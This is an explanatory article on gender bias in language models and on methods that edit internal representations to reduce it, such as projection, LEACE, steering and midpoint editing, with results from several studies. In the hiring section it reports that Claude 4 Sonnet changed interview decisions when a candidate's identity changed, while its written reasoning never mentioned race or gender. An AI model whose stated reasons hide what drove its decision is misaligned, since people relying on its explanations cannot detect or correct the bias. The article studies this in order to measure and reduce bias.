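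The rule is easy to apply when one user submits two identical proofs. It is harder to apply when Maria asks for salary advice, because the model has no matching question from Mike for comparison and must still determine whether her gender is relevant. The rule permits different treatment where the law or the context requires it, as with medical advice that depends on sex, but it does not justify the salary gaps in the experiment by Born and colleagues.

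The document also tells the model to think about which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. That passage is about the user's goals, but the same reasoning would apply to gender. Asking about gender is worthwhile if the answer would change the reply and the model can't easily cover both cases, as when a Portuguese speaker asks for their own biography in the third person. If someone wants a recipe, asking would be intrusive and pointless.

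OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks users' instructions above the model's own earlier messages, which have no authority. If a user writes "call me she", that should override any "he" the model has already written. Whether the model complies depends on its training, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

### Whether the model's idea of gender changes

All of this work measures assumptions about men and women, mostly in a model's output. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, argue that it misses a deeper assumption, that there are exactly two genders and that the body determines which one a person has. Debiasing typically weakens the link between words like "engineer" and "man" but leaves this assumption in place. A debiased model may still misgender transgender users or give someone medical advice for the wrong anatomy.

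To see what notion of gender models have, they gave 16 open models sentences such as "The person who has testosterone is" and measured the probability of endings including "a man", "a woman" and "nonbinary". They compared endings by the difference of their logarithms:

log P("a man" | context) − log P("nonbinary" | context)

The result is positive when "a man" is more likely. Women have testosterone too, so the sentence does not establish whether the person is a man or a woman, but the largest Llama and Mistral models rated the conventional gender more likely for all ten sex characteristics tested. A combined score for how strongly a model favours conventional pairings ranged from 0.42 for the smallest model to 3.22 for Mixtral 8x7B, and larger models generally scored higher.

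A set of 47 unrelated nouns, such as "courthouse", served as a baseline. Mixtral gave "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" lower probabilities than the typical unrelated noun, even though "The person who has testosterone is courthouse" is ungrammatical. In another test, which used 110 illnesses, models tended to associate words for transgender and non-binary people more with mental illnesses than with physical ones.

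*Gender Trouble* gives stronger evidence for the conventional notion of gender in models than for the claim that this notion survives debiasing. All 16 models, including versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral, had only been pretrained, and the researchers did not debias and retest any of them. Their warning that raters may reinforce the conventional notion is plausible, because raters probably share it, but they did not test this effect. *ProText* lends *Gender Trouble* some support, since it found that finished chatbots often replaced "they" with "he" or "she".

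In *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, Hafner (2025) accepts that developers have good reasons to remove the worst outputs, which can offend users or reinforce their prejudices. One can go further and argue that fewer wrong assumptions are what users need. Users don't see the probability a model assigns to "courthouse". A woman benefits when her meeting summary no longer refers to her as "he", whatever probabilities the model computed to produce it.

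That reply is convincing for pronouns, because a reader can see whether the pronoun is right. It is weaker for advice, because users can't see what someone else would have been told, and success on one test has predicted little about success on the next. It is weakest for non-binary users. Neutral wording would spare them a wrong "he" or "she", but if a chatbot still associates being non-binary with mental illness, it might bring up anxiety first when a user who mentions being non-binary asks about constant headaches.

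## What editing the internal representation can remove

New data, further training and instructions change a model's internal representation only indirectly. Anyone who can run an open model can also edit the representation directly, by changing the numbers passed from one layer to the next as the model runs. Steering adds a chosen direction to these numbers. Erasure removes a direction, so that a probe can no longer detect the attribute along that direction.

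Edits to a model's internal representation have worked well when the software was given the user's stated gender, or when gender should play no part in the answer, as in hiring. They have done much less to stop models from inferring gender from cues.

### Removing a direction from words

Researchers first tried erasure on word embeddings, where each word has one fixed list of numbers. Suppose v is the direction that separates "he" from "she", scaled to a length of 1. For a word with the list h, the product h·v measures how far the word leans toward "he". Projection subtracts exactly that much of v:

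h′ = h − (h·v)v

As an invented example with lists of two numbers, let v be (0.6, 0.8) and let h, the list for "engineer", be (2, 1). Then h·v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2v, which is (1.2, 1.6), from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with v is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

| Word | Before | Lean toward "he" (h·v) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| mechanic | (2.2, −0.4) | 1 | (1.6, −1.2) |
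| receptionist | (−2.2, 0.4) | −1 | (−1.6, 1.2) |
| nurse | (−2, −1) | −2 | (−0.8, 0.6) |

All four words now score 0 along v. But the first number is still positive for the two jobs stereotyped as male and negative for the two stereotyped as female, so anyone can still use it to separate the two groups.

Real embeddings had the same problem. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues derived a gender direction from ten pairs of gendered words. They set the projection onto this direction to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen." They also made each neutral word equally close to both members of dozens of gendered pairs. This removed the bias as they had defined it, the projection onto the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that the method mostly hid the bias.

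Researchers took the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly toward one gender before the edit, 500 each way, and had an algorithm sort their edited representations into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original lean 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 strongly gendered words predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. A rival method, which gathered gender into a single number that users could drop, left more gender information behind, and the same kind of classifier reached 96.5% accuracy.

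The reason is that projection barely changes how similar neutral words are to each other. "Nurse" is no longer close to "she" but is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg warn that a program trained to screen CVs could learn from such associations to prefer men without using a gendered word. The recovery rates they report are for the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary and would probably be lower for ordinary words. Still, a chatbot that infers a user's gender from clothing design relies on this kind of association.

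### What LEACE guarantees

An obvious remedy is iterative projection, in which researchers train a linear classifier to detect gender, remove the direction it uses, and repeat this on what remains until no classifier succeeds. This can take dozens of rounds, and each round may discard useful information along with gender. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used this method to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT, an older language model. After 20 rounds, the method had deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still identify parts of speech better than by guessing.

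Belrose and colleagues' method, LEACE, removes the gender information in one step by giving women and men the same average representation. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the representation, and the average of that sum over a group equals the sum computed from the group's average representation. Every weighted sum therefore has the same average for women and men, and a linear probe trained in the usual way gives the same answer for everyone. Belrose and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the average representations differ, some linear probe can beat a constant guess.

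In the invented example, projection left the two male-stereotyped jobs with an average of (1.2, −0.9) and the other two with (−1.2, 0.9), so a linear probe would still have worked. LEACE makes such averages equal while changing the representation as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average, and W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions. P picks out the direction along which the groups differ after rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, the edit removes only one direction. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that plain projection is the special case in which the data is already centred and varies equally in all directions.

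Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies that BERT had converted into numbers. After the erasure, a classifier's accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often it recognized their profession shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the team retrained the classifier on the erased numbers, the gap grew back to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. The erasure stopped the original classifier from using the information it had relied on, but retraining allowed it to recover much of that information from what remained in the numbers.

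LEACE does not protect against nonlinear methods of recovering gender. Suppose one number in the representation is 0 for every man, −1 for half of the women and 1 for the other half. The average is 0 for both groups, so a trained linear probe learns nothing from it, but a program that squares the number can identify every woman. The layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they can do this kind of calculation. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every nonlinear method without damaging the rest of the representation is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

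If software erases gender at one layer and one token of a chat model, the next layer can recover it from other tokens in the context, such as "clothing design" or "I'm a man". Software therefore has to erase gender at every layer in turn. It fits an eraser to the first layer, feeds the edited numbers to the second, fits another eraser to the result, and so on. It can't fit all the erasers to the unedited model at once, because each edit changes the numbers that later layers receive.

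Belrose and colleagues tried this procedure only on parts of speech. Erasing that information from LLaMA 7B raised the average error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect. The models evidently used the information, and removing information a model uses can make its predictions worse.

### Pushing toward a stated gender, and toward none

Neplenbroek and colleagues used steering to address the failure they had found, in which users state a gender and the model drifts toward the gender associated with their topics. The researchers took the weights θ that their probe uses to recognize the stated gender, multiplied them by a strength N, and added the result to the representation at several layers:

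h′ = h + Nθ

They report that the user's stated group then became the most likely word in more than 77% of conversations, and often in all of them. Some of their detailed results are lower, including 53 to 55% for non-binary users of Llama. The replies also improved, with one exception. The table shows, before and after steering, the share of replies to indirect requests, such as writing a bio, that mentioned only the stated gender.

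| User and topics | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, male topics | 41.4% → 68.5% | 54.2% → 86.6% | 26.2% → 91.7% |
| Man, female topics | 46.4% → 81.4% | 63.3% → 65.8% | 32.2% → 83.0% |
| Non-binary, female topics | 31.5% → 76.1% | 69.1% → 61.5% | 60.4% → 75.5% |
| Non-binary, male topics | 26.7% → 72.6% | 69.2% → 61.6% | 61.0% → 72.4% |

For women and men using Gemma and Llama, editing the internal representation eliminated replies that mentioned only the wrong gender. Llama did slightly worse with non-binary users, and the study does not establish why.

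The method needs a source for the user's gender, such as a setting or a control like the one in Chen and colleagues' dashboard. It also needs the right strength, which the researchers set at N = 200 for Gemma. At N = 500, Gemma's story about a man's hobby placed him in his "working son", and at a still higher N the text became mere repetition.

They then tried to stop the models from guessing gender by steering toward the probe's "no information" class in conversations where users had mentioned stereotyped topics but had not stated a gender. They conclude that, across all the attributes they studied, this generally made replies mention the stereotyped group more often. The results for gender were mixed. The share of replies that mentioned only the stereotyped gender fell by 5 to 7 percentage points in Gemma but rose by 1 to 4 points in Llama. In OLMo, it rose by 6 points after stereotypically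 male topics and did not change after stereotypically female ones.

Neutrality may be harder to reach than "male" because a push toward it can be too strong as well as too weak. When the target is "male", a push that is stronger than necessary still reaches it. But suppose one conversation has moved the representation 3 units toward "female" and another has moved it 1 unit. A push of 2 units toward "male" leaves the first conversation 1 unit toward "female" and the second 1 unit toward "male".

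The "no information" direction may also be the wrong one to add. The probe learned that class from greetings such as "Hello, I want to ask you some questions", so it may detect that users have not yet introduced themselves rather than that their gender is uncertain. If this direction is at right angles to the one for "female", adding any amount of it does not change the lean toward "female".

In OLMo, the "no information" and "female" directions seem to have overlapped. After female topics, steering toward "no information" raised the share of conversations in which "female" was the likeliest word from 74% to 99%. After male topics, it lowered the share in which "male" was the likeliest word from 95% to 52%. This looks more like a push toward "female" than a return to neutral.

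### Removing the effect of cues on film recommendations

Projection doesn't require choosing a strength, because it subtracts the whole component, whatever its size. Yan and colleagues tested it in August 2026 on models that had inferred gender from cues. GPT-4o wrote 50 scenarios, each with a neutral conversation and matching versions that contained cues to a gender, race or age. Each of the five user messages contained either one cue or a neutral substitute, and the assistant's topics stayed the same in every version. The user then asked for five films.

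For each pair, the team subtracted one internal representation from the other, using the last token of the request. They call the difference the activation contrast:

ΔA = A(conversation with cues, request) − A(neutral conversation, request)

The researchers divided the length of ΔA by the length of the representation for the request alone, |ΔA| / |A(request)|, to average over layers whose values differ in scale. To choose the layers, they copied the representation from the conversation with cues into the neutral one, one layer at a time. They kept the ten layers where this brought the model's next-token probabilities closest to those it gave after the cues. Changing the representation at those layers can therefore change the output.

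GPT-4o also labelled each recommended film as associated with men, with women or with neither. A human annotator agreed with 83% of the gender labels in a sample. The table shows the correlation between the size of the contrast and the increase in films associated with the gender of the cues, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Model | Male cues | Female cues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | 0.66 |
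| Mistral 7B | −0.16 | too few changes to measure |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

All the correlations are statistically significant except Mistral's for male cues and Phi-4's for female cues. The correlations don't prove that the models inferred a gender. A user who talks about a hobby may get films on a related subject simply because the subject came up, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish this from an inference about who the user is.

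To remove the effect of gender cues, they averaged the contrasts into a single direction v and subtracted it at a few layers with an adjustable strength α:

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

At α = 1 this is ordinary projection, which removes the component along v. In general, the edit multiplies that component by (1 − α). At α = 5, the highest strength tested, the component has four times its original size and the opposite sign, which is closer to steering than to erasure.

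They tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 8B on conversations with cues to two traits at once, and compared the edit with prompting the model to ignore demographics. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of films associated with either gender. The "best strength" column uses whichever edit strength reduced that share most, which favours the edit because the prompt was not tuned in this way.

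| Model | Other trait in the conversation | Exact removal (α = 1) | Best strength | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | race | +2.7 | +1.4 | −7.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | age | +0.6 | +0.6 | −6.6 |
| Mistral 7B | race | −0.9 | −16.9 | +2.2 |
| Mistral 7B | age | −0.5 | −3.9 | +5.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | race | −0.2 | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | age | +1.8 | −3.0 | +0.7 |

Exact removal had almost no effect on gendered films. For Llama, the prompt worked better than the edit at any strength. The edit worked for Mistral, while the prompt made its results slightly worse, but the large drop of 16.9 points required an edit strength of 5. That drop may also include gendered films that Mistral would have recommended without any cues, because the measure counts those too.

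The study's abstract is more positive, stating that removal is often more effective than prompting. This is true for race in some models, and on a second measure that compares the plots of the recommended films. On that measure, removing the gender direction at a strength of 5 moved Qwen3's recommendations about 2.5 to 2.8 times as far as the prompt did. But the measure picks up any change of plot, including changes unrelated to gender, and a random edit of similar size also shifted the plots at that strength.

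The edit sometimes affected other traits as well as gender. In Mistral, it lowered gendered films by 16.9 points and left films associated with a race almost unchanged (+0.4 points). In Qwen3, however, when conversations also contained age cues, removing gender lowered gendered films by 3.0 points and films associated with an age group by 12.8. The directions for different traits probably overlap, so subtracting one removes part of another. When a conversation contained two kinds of cue, combining the two separate contrasts reproduced much, but not all, of the joint contrast.

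The edit had little effect on general ability. On a sample of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points with exact removal and 2.8 points at the highest strength. Yan and colleagues did not check whether a probe could still detect gender after the edit, so the experiment doesn't show whether the edit removed the gender information or only hid it. They describe LEACE as a stronger method and leave it for later work.

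### Setting candidates to the midpoint

The best results from editing internal representations come from hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview candidates for computing jobs. They used real CVs and changed only the name and other signs of gender or race. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, which was enough to keep the bias small in simple tests. When the prompts also included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates for otherwise identical candidates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences favoured women over men and Black over white candidates, and the gender differences were generally smaller.

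The models' explanations of their decisions did not reveal this. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's identity changed, but neither race nor gender appeared in its written reasoning.

For four open models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B, and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3), the researchers edited the internal representation. They first found the direction u that separates the average representations of the two groups, using short invented scenarios unrelated to the CVs. Then they set each representation's position along u to the midpoint b between the groups:

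h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

The midpoint matters because zero may not be neutral. Suppose women average −1 along u and men average 3. Plain projection would move everyone to 0, which is closer to the women's average, while this edit moves everyone to the midpoint, 1. In early trials, setting the position to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

After the edit, bias was typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced racial bias when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, although the researchers had derived the direction from scenarios without such clues. They ran no equivalent test for gender. MMLU scores fell by less than half a point for Mistral and Gemma 2, by 1.1 points for the larger Gemma 3 model, and by 3.7 points for the smaller one.

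The edit also had a side effect in the realistic tests, where the smaller Gemma 3 accepted 53.5% of candidates before it and 67.0% after. Karvonen and Marks say such changes mainly reflect the correction of bias, but a rise of 13.5 points seems too large for that, since raising men to the women's rate, for example, would lift the overall rate by only half the gap between them. The edit probably made this model more lenient in general, so an employer would have to check how many people it accepts as well as whether it treats men and women alike.

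Several differences could explain why this edit worked much better than exact removal did for films. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited every token at every layer, so later layers were less able to recover gender from the CV. Yan and colleagues edited only a few layers. The CVs also differed only in signs of identity, whereas a hobby suggests certain films directly as well as suggesting a gender, so it may still affect which films are recommended after gender is removed.

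### Larger models, longer chats and questions where gender matters

These researchers edited gender only in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Karvonen and Marks also found bias in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but could test only those models' behaviour. The companies that run the leading models of 2026 could try the same edits, but no one appears to have published such a test for gender. A direction that works in a 27-billion-parameter model may not be enough in a much larger one, which could represent gender in more ways.

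Long conversations are also untested. The steering experiment ended after six rounds and the film experiment after five, while the hiring prompts were single requests. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that LEACE's guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit it. An eraser fitted to short introductions may miss some of the gender information after a hundred messages about work and family.

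The least explored risk is that editing could worsen answers that should depend on the user's gender. MMLU can't measure this, because the correct answers to its questions don't depend on who is asking. An edited model could score as well on MMLU as before and still greet a Portuguese-speaking woman with *bem-vindo* instead of *bem-vinda*, or leave out a symptom that matters mainly for women.

He and colleagues proved that some conflict is unavoidable when an attribute is correlated with the task. Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a collection are nurses, and one number in the representation is 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else. The number averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, so it carries information about gender. An eraser can equalize the averages by lowering the number by 0.3 for every woman and raising it by 0.3 for every man.

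| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Everyone else | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A probe trained on the whole collection can no longer predict gender from this number. But anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can read their gender from it perfectly. Setting the number to 0.5 for everyone would prevent this, but then nobody could use the number to find the nurses.

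The team confirmed the pattern in models that process images. In chest X-rays, a chest tube is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. After LEACE removed information about tubes, a classifier could still detect them among patients with the same diagnosis. A version of LEACE that equalizes the averages separately for each diagnosis recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that the original had lost.

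That solution works when the developer knows in advance which task the representation is for. A hospital can specify one diagnosis as the task, but a chatbot may get one question about salaries, where the user's gender should make no difference, and another about chest pain, where it might matter. Someone would have to decide for each request whether to switch the eraser on, and neither setting would be right for a message that asks about both.
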